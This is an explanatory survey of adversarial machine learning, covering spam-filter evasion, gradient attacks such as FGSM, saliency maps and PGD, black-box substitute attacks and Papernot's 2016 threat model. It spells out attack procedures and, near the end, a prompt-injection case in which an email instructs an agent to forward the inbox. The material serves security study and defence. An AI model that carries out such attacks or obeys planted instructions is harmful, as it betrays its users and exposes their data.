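# Adversarial machine learning and the security of AI systems, from 2016 to today

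## What is adversarial machine learning, and what was known before 2016?

Adversarial machine learning is the study of how someone can manipulate a system that learns from data, and how to prevent it. The attacker may act through the system's inputs, its training data, or the queries it answers. *Adversarial Machine Learning*, a paper by Huang, Joseph and colleagues that grew out of a 2010 talk, defined the subject as the study of "effective machine learning techniques against an adversarial opponent". Spam filters were the early targets. Researchers later turned to malware detectors, image recognition and eventually the language models behind chatbots.

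Developers of machine learning systems normally assume that the data a system receives in use will resemble its training data. This assumption is reasonable for weather records or X-rays, but it fails when the inputs come from someone who wants the system to get them wrong.

### Classifiers, gradients and distances

Most of the early research concerns classifiers. A classifier is a function that takes an input and returns one of a fixed set of labels, such as "spam" or "legitimate". The input is a list of numbers called features. An email's features might be a 1 or a 0 for each word in a vocabulary, depending on whether the word appears, and a picture's might be the brightness of each pixel. The function's parameters (usually written θ) are numbers that determine how it turns the features into a score. A linear classifier has one parameter, called a weight, for each feature. It multiplies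 each feature by its weight, adds the results and compares the total with a threshold. A neural network stacks many layers of such sums, with a simple nonlinear step between layers.

Training sets the classifier's parameters, θ. The developer collects examples with known labels and picks a loss, J(θ, x, y), a number that grows as the classifier does worse on input x with correct label y. An algorithm then changes θ in small steps to lower the average loss. It chooses the direction of each step by computing the gradient, which gives, for each parameter, the rate at which the loss would rise if that parameter rose slightly. After training, the developer usually freezes the parameters and puts the classifier to use. An attacker can manipulate the inputs to the finished classifier, which is called evasion, or the training data, which is called poisoning.

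Evasion often relies on the gradient of the same loss, computed with respect to the input x while θ is held fixed. This gradient shows, for every pixel, whether brightening it would raise or lower the loss, and it takes about as much computation as one step of training. The attacker uses it to change x so that the loss increases, whereas training changes θ to reduce the loss. An altered input that the classifier gets wrong is called an adversarial example, and the change is often one that a person would not notice.

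There are several ways to measure the size of "a change that a person would not notice", and *Towards Evaluating the Robustness of Neural Networks* (2016) compares attacks under three of them. L0 is the number of features changed, regardless of how much each changed. L2 is the straight-line distance, the square root of the sum of the squared changes. L∞ is the largest change to any single feature. These measures can rank the same changes differently. Take an image of 784 pixels, each between 0 and 1. Raising three pixels by 0.4 gives an L0 of 3, an L2 of about 0.69 and an L∞ of 0.4. Raising all 784 pixels by 0.02 gives a larger L0 of 784, but a smaller L2 of 0.56 and a smaller L∞ of 0.02. Anyone who sets a perturbation budget, the largest change the attacker may make, therefore has to specify which distance it uses.

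Language models fit the same description. A language model is a neural network that takes in text and assigns a probability to every possible next word or word fragment. Choosing one, appending it to the input and repeating the process generates text. An AI agent is a language model with tools it can use to act, such as email, files or a browser. The research before 2016 involved neither language models nor agents.

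### Spam, 2004 to 2006

Many accounts start the field in 2014, with the discovery that deep neural networks are easy to fool. Biggio and Roli (2017), in *Wild Patterns*, call this the primary misconception about the subject. They put the first real work in 2004, and point out that a major machine-learning conference already had a workshop on adversarial environments in 2007. (Even before the spam papers, Matsumoto and colleagues had fooled fingerprint readers with fakes made of a plastic-like material.)

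The spam filters of the time were mostly linear classifiers. A typical one gave each word a score, the logarithm of how much more often the word appeared in spam than in legitimate mail. It added up the scores of the words in a message and blocked the message if the total was too high. A spammer could therefore keep words like "free" and "sale" and still get past the filter by adding enough words common in legitimate mail to outweigh them.

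John Graham-Cumming, who wrote the spam filter POPFile, demonstrated this at a conference at MIT in January 2004. His attack used a second, "evil" copy of POPFile to learn which added words got messages past the first. Atwood, summarising the slides in *POPFile vs. POPFile*, wrote that the evil copy wins, provided the spammer gets feedback about which messages arrive. A hidden image that loads when the recipient opens the mail would be enough. In a mailing-list post that February, *spam classification breaker*, Graham-Cumming (2004) attributed the flaw to the filters being naive: "they'll accept a hammy word no matter where it appears" ("ham" is legitimate mail).

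Wittel and Wu, in *On Attacking Statistical Spam Filters*, tried a cruder attack that needed no feedback from the filter. They padded one short spam message with random words from a dictionary or a list of common English words, making 1,000 variants at each length. With 100 dictionary words added, the filter SpamBayes classified no variants as legitimate, but it classified most as unsure. With 100 common words, 943 of the 1,000 variants passed as legitimate, and adding the original spam to the training data only reduced this to 735. Another filter, CRM114, caught every variant of both kinds. The attack's success therefore depended a good deal on the filter, though tests of two filters with one source message are weak evidence of how much.

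*Adversarial Classification* (Dalvi, Domingos and colleagues, 2004) formalizes the contest as a game between a classifier and an adversary, each with costs and payoffs. Changing a feature has a cost for the adversary, since a spam message that no longer sells the product is worthless. The adversary alters a message only if the lowest-cost change that gets it past the filter costs less than the payoff for success. In one experiment, each added word cost 1 and a delivered spam message was worth 20, so the adversary could add up to 20 words. An ordinary filter missed 94 of the 481 spam messages before the attack and all 481 after it.

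They also built an adversary-aware filter. For each message, it works out which spam messages the adversary would have changed into that exact message, and counts the probabilities of those originals as evidence that the message is spam. It missed 93 of the 481 altered messages, about as many as the ordinary filter had missed with no attack, and it blocked no legitimate mail. When the adversary replaced words with synonyms instead, the gap between the filters was smaller, with the ordinary filter missing 408 messages and the adversary-aware one missing 164.

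This recovery is impressive, but it depended heavily on information about the adversary's costs and on the correct assumption that the adversary was playing the best response to an ordinary filter. Dalvi and colleagues also let both sides keep adapting over many rounds. In the word-adding version, the two sides never reached a stable state. Words that the adversary had overused lost their value as camouflage, fell out of use, and then became good camouflage again. The aware filter did better than the ordinary one in every round, but its performance oscillated between two levels.

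The adversary in that game also had full knowledge of the filter, which is now known as a white-box attack. Lowd and Meek (2005), in *Adversarial Learning*, considered this unrealistic and asked what an attacker could do who only sends messages and observes which ones are blocked (a black-box attack). For a linear classifier with continuous features, their procedure is short enough to describe in full:

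1. Start with one blocked message and one that gets through. Change the features of the blocked message, one at a time, to match the other. When the verdict flips, the feature that changed last must have a non-zero weight.
2. Adjust that feature by repeated halving until the message sits almost exactly on the threshold.
3. For every other feature, find how far it has to move before the verdict flips. A feature with a large weight needs only a small move, so the distances reveal the relative weights.
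4. Go back to the message the attacker wants to send, and change the feature with the most weight per unit of cost.

Words are harder because each one is either present or absent, so an attacker can't adjust them gradually. Lowd and Meek proved that even determining whether a given word can ever affect the filter's verdict is NP-complete, meaning that no efficient general solution is known. But the attacker doesn't need to know the filter's weights. An attacker can start with a message that gets through and bring it closer to the intended spam, undoing one change or replacing two changes with one whenever the result still passes. Lowd and Meek proved that the final message never has more than twice the minimum number of changes.

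In practice the attack did better than that. Lowd and Meek trained two filters on 500,000 hand-labelled Hotmail messages and ran the attack 1,000 times for each combination of filter and word list. In over half the runs, it changed at most 17% more words than the minimum needed. Against one of the filters, with a list of 1,000 common words, the attack typically changed 12 words and needed about 10,000 queries. That is a lot of test messages, but perhaps not for a spammer who sends millions. These figures exclude the runs in which the attack failed to start, 16% for one filter and 28% for the other.

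In 2006, Barreno and colleagues asked whether machine learning was fit for hostile settings and classified attacks on it in three ways that Biggio and Roli still build on. The first is influence, meaning whether the attacker can alter the training data or only the inputs to a finished system. The second is the kind of damage. An attack that gets spam into the inbox breaches integrity, while one that makes a filter block so much real mail that people switch it off breaches availability. The third is specificity, which ranges from attacks on one chosen message to attacks on any message. The threat model that Papernot and colleagues published in 2016 similarly covers what an attacker wants, knows and can do.

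### From weights to gradients

Some researchers still hoped that the problem was limited to linear classifiers. In 2013 Šrndić and Laskov built a detector for malicious PDF files using a support vector machine, a type of classifier that can draw a curved boundary between classes. The most aggressive attack they could devise against it worked on 0.025% of the malicious files. They guessed, without proof, that the classifier's nonlinear transformation was too hard for an attacker to invert.

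An attacker can evade a nonlinear classifier without inverting its function, by using the gradient of its score to decide how to change the input. Biggio and colleagues published this attack the same year. The attacker starts with a malicious input and repeatedly makes small changes that the gradient shows will make it look more innocent, keeping the total change within a set limit. The attack defeated nonlinear support vector machines and neural networks, including on images of handwritten digits. It also worked when the attacker had no access to the target and trained a stand-in on similar data, because inputs that fooled the stand-in tended to fool the target as well. Šrndić and Laskov then used the method to show that PDF detectors like theirs were vulnerable after all. This history comes from Biggio and Roli, who are describing Biggio's own work and have an interest in who was first.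 But their diagnosis of the PDF case is hard to dispute, because the original test used an attack suited to linear classifiers, and withstanding it was little evidence that the detector could withstand others.

Szegedy, Zaremba and colleagues (2013) reached nearly the same idea in *Intriguing properties of neural networks*, though their aim was to understand what deep networks had learned, not to study spammers. Given an image x and a wrong label l, they looked for the smallest change r, measured by L2 norm, that would make the network assign l to x + r while keeping every pixel in its permitted range. Solving that exactly is hard, so they used a standard optimisation routine called L-BFGS to minimise a weighted sum of the size of r and the loss for label l, and searched for the weighting that gave the smallest successful change.

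According to Biggio and Roli, Szegedy and colleagues expected to see the objects or the background visibly altered, but the resulting images looked like the original photographs. AlexNet, a leading image network of the time, labelled every picture in one altered set "ostrich". The average distortion over 64 examples was about 0.0065 per pixel on a scale from 0 to 1. They found such alterations for every image they tried, on every network they studied.

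Szegedy and colleagues also found that random noise does far less harm than a chosen change. On MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits, a classifier was still right about half the time under noise so heavy that people could hardly read the digits, while a change roughly one-sixteenth that size, chosen by the search, brought accuracy to zero. The examples also transferred between networks. Those made for one small network fooled a similar network of a different size in 20% of cases, and those made for the second fooled the first in 7%, while larger random noise fooled neither. Some examples also fooled networks trained on entirely separate images.

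Their tables also contain a clue that depth was not the cause. A plain linear classifier needed an average distortion of 0.062 before it got everything wrong, and two neural networks needed about the same, 0.058 and 0.065.

### The fast gradient sign method

In *Explaining and Harnessing Adversarial Examples*, Goodfellow, Shlens and Szegedy (2014) argued that deep networks are fooled because they behave too much like linear classifiers. Other researchers had suspected that the cause was the networks' extreme nonlinearity. From the linear explanation, the paper derived an attack that requires very little computation.

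Suppose the attacker may change each feature by at most ε, which is a budget in L∞. If the loss is roughly linear near x, then adding a change η raises it by about the sum, over all features, of each feature's change times its slope. Every term in that sum can be made as large as possible separately: move the feature up by the full ε if its slope is positive, and down by the full ε if it is negative. This gives the fast gradient sign method,

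η = ε · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, x, y)),

where ∇ₓ J is the gradient of the loss with respect to the input, and "sign" replaces each slope by +1 or −1 (or 0 if it is flat). The altered input is x + η. It takes one gradient computation, where the search of Szegedy and colleagues took many. Later attacks repeat the step or refine it.

The arithmetic of an attack is exact for a linear classifier, such as one whose weights all have size 0.1, some positive and some negative. This classifier gives label A when the score is above zero and label B when it is below, and the original input scores 1. The attacker shifts every feature by 0.02, lowering features with positive weights and raising those with negative weights. Each shift lowers the score by 0.02 × 0.1 = 0.002.

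| Number of features | Largest single change (L∞) | Total size of change (L2) | Drop in score | New score | Label |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.2 | 0.8 | A |
| 1,000 | 0.02 | 0.63 | 2 | −1 | B |

No feature changed more in the second case than in the first, but only the second prediction flips. The drop is ε times the average size of a weight times the number of features, so it grows in proportion to the number of features while the largest change to any one feature stays the same. With these numbers, the label flips at 500 features, and a small photograph has thousands.

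The example also shows why random noise has so little effect. If each of the 1,000 features shifts by 0.02 in a random direction, most of the effects cancel, and the score typically changes by about 0.06. The attacker changes it by 2 because all the small shifts push the score the same way.

The example keeps the starting score at 1 as features are added. In a real classifier, more features may also mean a higher starting score, in which case vulnerability depends on how large the score is compared with the sum of the sizes of the weights. In many real classifiers, the score is small by that measure. Goodfellow and colleagues trained a linear classifier to tell handwritten 3s from 7s with a 1.6% error rate. At ε = 0.25, the error rate was 99%. People could still read the digits easily, even with changes of a quarter of the full brightness range, because each pixel in these images is essentially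 ink or no ink. The same budget made a neural network misclassify 89.4% of digits, with an average confidence of 97.6% in its answers. On a large photograph classifier, an ε of 0.007, about the smallest step that an ordinary image file can record, was enough to change the label of an image.

The attack works on deep networks, but its success does not settle whether the linear explanation is right about them. The explanation does account for transfer, which counts in its favour. Szegedy and colleagues had pictured adversarial examples as rare "pockets" in the space of possible images, and it would be odd for two networks to have their pockets in the same places. If instead nearly any sufficiently large step in the right general direction causes a mistake, and different networks learn similar weights from similar data, we should expect them to share mistakes. Goodfellow and colleagues found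 that when a neural network and a linear classifier both got an altered digit wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 84.6% of the time. The researchers did not claim that the linear explanation accounted for every shared mistake.

Two years later, *A Boundary Tilting Persepective on the Phenomenon of Adversarial Examples* (2016) still described the linear explanation as "currently generally accepted". Many neural networks are piecewise linear, meaning that the space of inputs divides into regions and the output is exactly linear inside each one. *Computing Linear Restrictions of Neural Networks* (2019) tested the explanation directly by following the straight line from normal inputs to their fast-gradient-sign versions. It found that the two ends lay in different regions, with significantly more nonlinearity along the way than in a random direction. This contradicts the assumption that the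 network is linear around the input. The linear explanation could still be partly right, because the output can change fairly steadily along a line that crosses many regions, which may be why a one-step attack succeeds as often as it does. For deep networks, it seems to be a useful approximation but probably not the whole cause.

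## What did Papernot and colleagues establish in 2016?

A citation to "Papernot et al. (2016)" can mean any of several papers. Nicolas Papernot was then a PhD student at Pennsylvania State University, working with Patrick McDaniel, according to USENIX's *Nicolas Papernot*, a short biography. The bibliography dblp lists eleven preprints with Papernot among the authors between November 2015 and November 2016. These are the eight with Papernot as first author:

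| Posted | Title | Subject | Published |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nov 2015 | *Distillation as a Defense to Adversarial Perturbations against Deep Neural Networks* | Defensive distillation, a defence that later failed | 2016 |
| Nov 2015 | *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings* | The saliency-map attack, which changes only a few features | 2016 |
| Feb 2016 | *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Deep Learning Systems using Adversarial Examples* | Attacking a hidden model through a substitute | 2017, retitled |
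| Apr 2016 | *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* | Attacks on networks that read sequences | 2016 |
| May 2016 | *Transferability in Machine Learning* | The substitute attack on other types of model | – |
| Jul 2016 | *On the Effectiveness of Defensive Distillation* | A follow-up on the defence | – |
| Oct 2016 | *Semi-supervised Knowledge Transfer for Deep Learning from Private Training Data* | PATE, a way to train on private data | 2017 |
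| Nov 2016 | *Towards the Science of Security and Privacy in Machine Learning* | A threat model and survey of the field | 2018, retitled |

Of the other three papers, one is about malware detectors, one is about training detectors with information that is unavailable when they are used, and one introduced the CleverHans software.

In the last paper in the table, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2016) tried to organise the whole field. They called it an "SoK", short for "systematization of knowledge", a type of security paper that sorts existing results instead of adding a new attack. Their paper contains a threat model, an explanation of attacks in terms of learning theory, and a "no free lunch" theorem. The 2018 conference version, *SoK: Security and Privacy in Machine Learning*, keeps the threat model but leaves out the theorem and most of the learning theory.

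### A threat model for the whole pipeline

A claim that a system is secure has no definite meaning without a statement of what an attacker wants, knows and can do. In the December 2016 blog post *Breaking things is easy*, Papernot and Goodfellow wrote that most machine learning had so far assumed "a very weak threat model, in which there is no opponent".

The 2016 threat model starts with the attack surface, which is all the places where an attacker could interfere. Papernot and colleagues identified these by following the data through four stages. A sensor or database supplies the raw data, software converts it into features, the model computes an output, and a person or machine acts on that output. An attacker could also interfere with the source of the training data.

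Papernot and colleagues sorted the attacker's goals by the three properties that computer security traditionally protects: confidentiality, integrity and availability. As with spam filters, an attacker breaches integrity by making the model produce an output the attacker has chosen, and availability by stopping other people from using the system or whatever depends on it. An attacker who breaches confidentiality learns the model's parameters, which may be valuable intellectual property, or the data used to train it, such as patients' records. Papernot and colleagues treated the privacy of the people in the data as a closely related fourth property.

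Papernot and colleagues point out that availability is hard to define for a model on its own. If someone shows a self-driving car an image that makes it stop in the middle of a motorway, the vision model has given a wrong output, but the loss of availability comes from the car blocking the road.

Attackers also differ in what they can do. During training, the weakest can only read some of the training data, which is enough to train a substitute model and practise attacks on it. Stronger attackers can insert or alter examples, and the strongest can change the learning algorithm. Once the model is in use, an attack is white-box if the attacker has even partial knowledge of the model's internals, and black-box otherwise. The paper is a little inconsistent about this boundary, because its definitions count knowledge of the training data as white-box, but its table of published attacks includes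 black-box attackers with access to that data.

That table also showed what nobody had done yet. In 2016, it listed several ways to make a black-box model give *some* wrong answer, but none to make it give a particular wrong answer. The 2018 version reports progress on this by attackers who built an input that fools several substitute models at once.

### The threat model applied to an intrusion detector

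A recurring example in the paper is a system that watches a computer network for break-ins. Writing a threat model for this system takes four steps.

1. **Follow the data.** A program records the packets that arrive at the network. Software reduces the recording to features, such as packet headers and facts about each connection. The model estimates the probability that the traffic is an attack. If the probability is high, the system blocks the sender's address or shuts down part of the network.
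2. **Find where the attacker can interfere.** An outsider can't edit the features directly but does control the packets. Any change therefore has to survive the recording and conversion, and the packets still have to work as a break-in. If the detector regularly retrains on recent traffic, the same packets also become training data.
3. **State the goal.** An attack on integrity gets a break-in past the detector. The attacker may not even need the model to call the traffic normal. If the system only raises an alarm above some level of confidence, it is enough to push the confidence below that level. An attack on availability does the opposite, making harmless traffic look so dangerous that the system shuts down its own network. An attack on confidentiality copies the model, perhaps to rehearse a later break-in.
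4. **State the attacker's knowledge.** An insider may have the model itself and can compute its gradients. An eavesdropper may have only recorded traffic. An outsider with neither can often still send packets and see how the network reacts.

A threat model lets a defender make a claim that can be tested, such as "an outsider who can send packets and see which ones the system blocks, but can't influence retraining, will not get a known exploit through". It also helps the defender choose defences. Screening the training data may stop an attacker from gradually shifting what the detector classifies as normal traffic, but it does nothing against an attacker who alters a break-in to get past the finished model. The threat model doesn't show which of these attackers is more likely, which a defender with a limited budget also needs to know.

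### Why an accurate model can still be easy to attack

Papernot and colleagues explained these attacks using PAC learning, a standard theory of when learning from examples works. (PAC stands for "probably approximately correct".) The theory assumes that every pair of an input and its correct label comes at random from one fixed distribution, D. The learner has a set of functions to choose from, H, such as all linear classifiers. The risk of a function h, written r(h), is its average loss over D. Let h* be the function in H with the lowest risk, and ĥ the one that training actually finds. If there is enough training data, and training comes close to minimising the loss on it, then

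P(|r(h*) − r(ĥ)| ≤ ε) ≥ 1 − δ.

With probability at least 1 − δ, training finds a function whose average loss is within ε of the best available.

This guarantee has two limits that matter for security. It covers only the average loss, so the model may be wrong about every input of some rare kind. It also holds only if the inputs the model receives in use come from D, the distribution from which the training data was drawn.

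For example, suppose that an intrusion detector gets only one kind of connection wrong, those with some odd combination of features, and that these make up one connection in a thousand. Its measured accuracy is 99.9%, but that is an average over ordinary traffic. An attacker who sends only the odd connections succeeds every time. Poisoning also changes the distribution, but the attacker does this during training, so the model learns to do well on the wrong one.

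This seems right to me as far as it goes, but it leaves the most surprising part of the evidence unexplained.

Szegedy and colleagues had found errors within a tiny distance of every image they tried. PAC theory allows for errors in rare regions but gives no reason to expect those regions so close to ordinary inputs. To explain this closeness, Papernot and colleagues relied on the linear explanation of Goodfellow and colleagues, which is only an approximation for deep networks.

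### The "no free lunch" theorem

Theorists already measured the strength of a poisoning attack by the share of the training data that the attacker controls. Kearns and Li had proved that a learner can limit its error to ε only if this share is at most ε/(1 + ε), or about 9% for a model that must be 90% accurate. Papernot and colleagues wanted a comparable measure for attacks on a trained model.

Let L be the average loss of h*, the best function in H, on the ordinary data distribution D. An attacker replaces D with another distribution, Ḋ. The attack is "α-effective" if even the function in H that does best on Ḋ has an average loss of L + α there. The attacker therefore has to find inputs that no function in H handles well, even one fitted to the attack. Fooling only the classifier in use is not enough, since the defender might fix that by adding the attacker's inputs to the training data.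 The paper gives the example of a linear classifier and a true boundary that is nearly straight except in one corner, where it curves sharply. If the attacker sends only inputs from that corner, no straight line will do well.

The theorem has three assumptions:

- There is so much training data that the learner finds the best function in H.
- An attacker is present with probability q, which is not extremely close to 0 or 1.
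- The attacker, when present, uses an attack that is at least α₀-effective, where α₀ is above zero.

Under these assumptions, every function in H has an expected loss of at least L + qα₀.

The proof takes two steps. When the attacker is present, the loss is at least L + α₀, because by definition no function in H does better against this attack. When the attacker is absent, the loss is at least L, because no function in H does better on ordinary data. Weighting the two cases by their probabilities gives

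q(L + α₀) + (1 − q)L = L + qα₀.

If the best classifier gets 2% of ordinary inputs wrong, the attack adds 30 percentage points to the error rate, and an attacker is present 10% of the time, the overall error rate is at least 5%. Choosing at random among several functions in H doesn't help, because the loss of the mixture is an average of their losses, which are all subject to the same bound.

The proof is sound, but the result follows mostly from the definition. The theorem assumes an attack that no function in H can withstand and averages its damage with the ordinary loss. Papernot and colleagues leave open when such attacks exist, and argue only that they are probably common. The theorem also places no limit on how far the attacker may move an input, so it has no direct bearing on changes too small for a person to notice.

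The paper also does not show that a more robust model must be less accurate. A classifier that was right about every possible input would be impossible to fool. The abstract refers to "the opposing relationship between model accuracy and resilience to adversarial manipulation", but in the body Papernot and colleagues call the choice between robustness and better prediction a false one.

Under a companion theorem, if a defender switches to a richer set of functions, H′, which contains H and can lower the loss by at least β on any distribution, then some function in H′ has an expected loss below L + qα₀ − β. This holds only against an attack chosen to be effective against H, and an attacker who adapts to H′ can cancel the benefit. The proof also has a gap. The definition of a richer set guarantees a good function for ordinary data and a good one for the attacker's data, but these may be different,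 and the proof uses the second for both. The conclusion follows if H′ contains a single function that is good enough on both.

In practice, a richer model needs more data, and with a fixed dataset it may overfit, meaning that it learns accidents of the training examples. Papernot and colleagues think the real tension between robustness and accuracy arises here. Their argument is plausible, but neither theorem proves it, because both assume plentiful data. *Is attacking machine learning easier than defending it?*, a February 2017 blog post by Goodfellow and Papernot, obscures that assumption by describing the theorem as showing a tension "when learning from limited data".

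The same post clears up a likely confusion with David Wolpert's older "no free lunch" theorem, which states that no learning algorithm beats any other on new inputs when averaged over all possible datasets. That theorem applies only if we assume nothing about the problem, whereas research on adversarial examples assumes that a small change to an input leaves its correct label the same. Goodfellow and Papernot concluded that nobody yet knew whether defence was hopeless in theory.

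### CleverHans and shared attack code

In 2016 Papernot and Goodfellow released CleverHans, an open-source library of attacks, largely because accuracy under attack can't by itself show whether a model is robust or the tester wrote a weak version of the attack. The library is named after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was really reading the questioner's body language. Goodfellow (2018), in *Defense Against the Dark Arts*, compared the horse to models that get the right answer for the wrong reason.

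A researcher gives the library a model and an input, and it returns an adversarial example. Teams that use it can therefore test their defences with the same implementation of an attack. The documentation, first posted in October 2016 and later revised as *Technical Report on the CleverHans v2.1.0 Adversarial Examples Library*, also has rules for reporting results. Researchers should state the library's version, the attack and all its settings. If a bug fix changes any benchmark result, the first part of the version number goes up, and researchers should not compare results from before and after the fix. By version 2.1.0 the library had eleven attacks and one defence, adversarial training, which trains a model on adversarial examples generated against it.

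*A Survey on Resilient Machine Learning* (2017) lists CleverHans alongside two similar libraries, AdversariaLib and ALFASVMLib. *A reading survey on adversarial machine learning* (2023) adds Foolbox and IBM's Adversarial Robustness Toolbox.

Some of the claims for the library were too strong. According to the technical report, researchers who use it "can be assured" that high accuracy on a benchmark means a robust model. But a standard attack tests only whether a model withstands that attack. Goodfellow and Papernot themselves reported that models trained to resist fast, one-step attacks usually failed against slower, many-step attacks. Shared code was an improvement because it made results comparable, but it couldn't replace an attack designed for a particular defence.

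### What was new since 2006

Much of the threat model had appeared in earlier work. *Can Machine Learning Be Secure?* (Barreno, Nelson and colleagues, 2006) classified attacks by influence, type of damage and specificity and, like the 2016 paper, used an intrusion detector as its main example. By 2011, Huang and colleagues had extended that scheme in several of the directions the 2016 paper took.

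| | Barreno and colleagues, 2006 | Huang and colleagues, 2011 | Papernot and colleagues, 2016 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Damage | Integrity, availability | Adds the privacy of users | Adds theft of the model itself |
| Attacker's knowledge | Learning algorithm assumed public | Separates knowledge of algorithm, features and data | White-box or black-box, subdivided by access to inputs, outputs and data |
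| Attacker's power | Can or can't influence training | Adds limits on how many examples, or how much of each, the attacker can change | Reading, inserting or altering data, or changing the algorithm |
| What is under attack | The learner | The learner, with limits set by the application | Every stage from sensor to action |

The clearest addition is in the last row. Barreno and colleagues stated that they would not discuss how a system turns network events into data for the learner. Papernot and colleagues included that conversion in the attack surface, because changes an attacker makes in the physical world must still work after it. For instance, a pattern printed on a pair of glasses has to fool a face recognition system after a camera has photographed it. Huang and colleagues had partly addressed this, with examples such as a spammer who controls the text of an email but not the information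 that mail servers add in transit.

The 2016 paper also put then-recent attacks on deep networks into the same scheme as older work on spam and intrusion detection. I think it is more a good synthesis than a new theory.

 

### What the threat model left out

Papernot and colleagues limited most of the paper to classification. Their threat model suits a system, such as the intrusion detector, that takes an input with one correct answer and acts on the model's answer by a fixed rule. An AI agent that reads someone's email and can send replies also roughly fits the four stages. A message arrives, software converts it to text, the model generates an output, and the mail program carries it out.

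Unlike the packets an intrusion detector inspects, an agent's input can contain instructions that give it a new task. The agent receives its user's request and a stranger's email as the same kind of text, and the email may include a request to forward the whole inbox. Planting instructions in this way is called prompt injection. The attacker does not need gradients or imperceptible changes, only a sentence that the model will follow. Under the 2016 scheme, the result would be a breach of integrity, but the scheme does not address whose instructions the system should obey.

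The 2018 version comes closer because it adds a trust model, which divides the people around a system into data owners, providers, consumers and outsiders, and assigns each a level of trust. The outsiders include people who can only influence the inputs, which describes the stranger with the email quite well. The paper does not discuss how a model could identify which of these people wrote each part of its input.

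Tools also increase the damage a mistake can do. A classifier fooled by an attacker can only return another label from its list, while a fooled agent can do anything its tools permit, and the output of each step becomes part of the input to the next. In 2018 Papernot and colleagues wrote that a secure model was necessary but not sufficient for the security of the system around it, and left the wider system to future work. For agents, a secure model may not even be necessary, since a mail program that blocks all messages to addresses outside the company would prevent some of the damage even if the model had been completely fooled.

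## How does an attacker find an input that fools a model?

An attacker starts from an input x that the model labels correctly and looks for a change δ, no larger than the perturbation budget, that makes the model label x + δ incorrectly. There are usually far too many possible changes to try them all. Even an image of 784 pixels that are each either black or white has 2^784 possible versions, so attacks use search methods that need far fewer attempts. An untargeted attack succeeds with any wrong label, while a targeted attack needs one specific label that the attacker picked beforehand, which is usually harder.

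The search method depends on what the attacker can observe. A white-box attacker can follow the model's gradient and may need only a few steps. A black-box attacker has to query the model many times or build an imitation of it.

### Changing a few features a lot

The fast gradient sign method changes every feature by a small amount. In *The Limitations of Deep Learning in Adversarial Settings*, Papernot, McDaniel and colleagues (2015) instead changed a few features as much as possible. Their attack is targeted and requires knowledge of the network's architecture and parameters, but not its training data.

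For each feature i, the attacker computes two slopes. Let aᵢ be the rate at which the target class's score rises as feature i rises, and bᵢ the rate at which the scores of all the other classes, added together, rise. The "saliency map" then rates each feature:

S(i) = 0 if aᵢ < 0 or bᵢ > 0, and S(i) = aᵢ · |bᵢ| otherwise.

The attacker raises the feature with the highest rating, recomputes the slopes at the new input, and repeats until the model gives the target label or the budget runs out. One step with three features looks like this:

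| Feature | Effect on target class (a) | Effect on all other classes (b) | Rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 0.5 | −0.2 | 0.10 |
| B | 0.4 | −0.4 | 0.16 |
| C | 0.9 | +0.3 | 0 |

The attacker raises B. Feature C has the strongest effect on the target class, but it scores zero because raising it also helps the other classes. The rule is only a heuristic, since raising C would still have gained the target class 0.6 on the others, nearly as much as the 0.7 from raising A.

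The rule proved too strict for single pixels, so Papernot and colleagues searched for pairs, adding the slopes of two pixels before applying it. In their example, one pixel has a = 5 and b = 0.1, and another has a = −0.5 and b = −6. Neither qualifies alone, but together they have a = 4.5 and b = −5.9. A 784-pixel image has about 307,000 pairs, and larger groups would have taken much more computation to check. The researchers also measured the slopes just before the network converts its scores into probabilities, because that conversion produces extreme slopes. It would also make b redundant. Probabilities add up to 1, so any gain for the target class would be an equal loss for the others, and b would always equal −a.

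The test used a small network and 30,000 images of handwritten digits. For each image, the attack tried to make the network give each of the nine wrong labels, changing at most 14.5% of the pixels. It succeeded in 97.10% of the 270,000 attempts. Successful attempts changed an average of 4.02% of the pixels, or about 32 of 784, and each took less than a second. Darkening pixels instead of brightening them worked only 64.7% of the time.

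The attack set every altered pixel to full brightness, so the images have visible specks. Papernot and colleagues wrote that people could not perceive the changes, but their survey tested whether people could still read the digits. Participants named the right digit about 90% of the time when the attack had changed less than 14.29% of the pixels, compared with 95.3% for untouched images. The digits stayed readable despite the visible changes, which is enough for many attacks.

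### Taking many small steps

A single gradient step works well only if the slopes at the starting point stay roughly right all the way to the edge of the budget. In deep networks they often don't. Projected gradient descent (PGD) takes many small steps and recomputes the gradient after each one:

xₖ₊₁ = Π( xₖ + α · sign(∇ₓ J(θ, xₖ, y)) ).

Here α is the size of a step, and Π is the projection. If a step takes any feature more than ε from its original value, the projection moves it back to the limit. Suppose that a pixel has a brightness of 100 on the usual scale of 0 to 255, with ε = 8 and α = 2. If the gradient keeps pointing upward, the pixel reaches 108 after four steps and stays there. If the sign of its slope flips once the other pixels have moved, the pixel can come back down, which a one-step attack has no chance to do. Attackers usually begin at a random point within the budget and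 run the search several times. (The method is "descent" only on the loss with its sign reversed.)

Kurakin, Goodfellow and Bengio had already repeated the fast gradient sign step in 2016. Mądry, Makelov and colleagues (2017), in *Towards Deep Learning Models Resistant to Adversarial Attacks*, studied how good the repeated version is. They tested it on a network that they had trained to resist it, using CIFAR-10, a collection of small colour photographs in ten classes. With ε = 8, the network had these accuracies:

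| Attack | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 87.3% |
| Fast gradient sign method | 56.1% |
| PGD, 7 steps | 50.0% |
| PGD, 20 steps | 45.8% |

Anyone who had tried only the one-step attack would have overestimated the network's accuracy under attack by more than ten percentage points.

To test whether a better search could do more damage, Mądry and colleagues ran PGD from 100,000 random starting points for each of several images. The runs ended at many different altered images, with changes almost at right angles to one another but very similar losses. They conjectured that no attack relying only on gradients would do much better than PGD. The evidence is decent but indirect, since all the runs used the same method, and they acknowledged that isolated, more damaging inputs could exist. Restarts did help somewhat. On a network for handwritten digits, 20 runs of 100 steps reduced accuracy to 89.3%,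 compared with 91.8% after one run.

PGD sets a limit on the size of the change and searches for the most damaging change within it. Other white-box attacks, including the Carlini-Wagner attack, search for the smallest change that fools the model.

### Attacking a copy

An attacker without the model's parameters has no gradient to follow. In the black-box attack of Papernot, Jha and colleagues (2016), in *Practical Black-Box Attacks against Machine Learning*, the attacker trains a substitute on the target's own answers and computes gradients on that. To attack a digit classifier:

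1. Collect a few images of each digit. They need not come from the target's training data.
2. Send them to the target and record the label it returns for each.
3. Train a substitute network on these labelled images.
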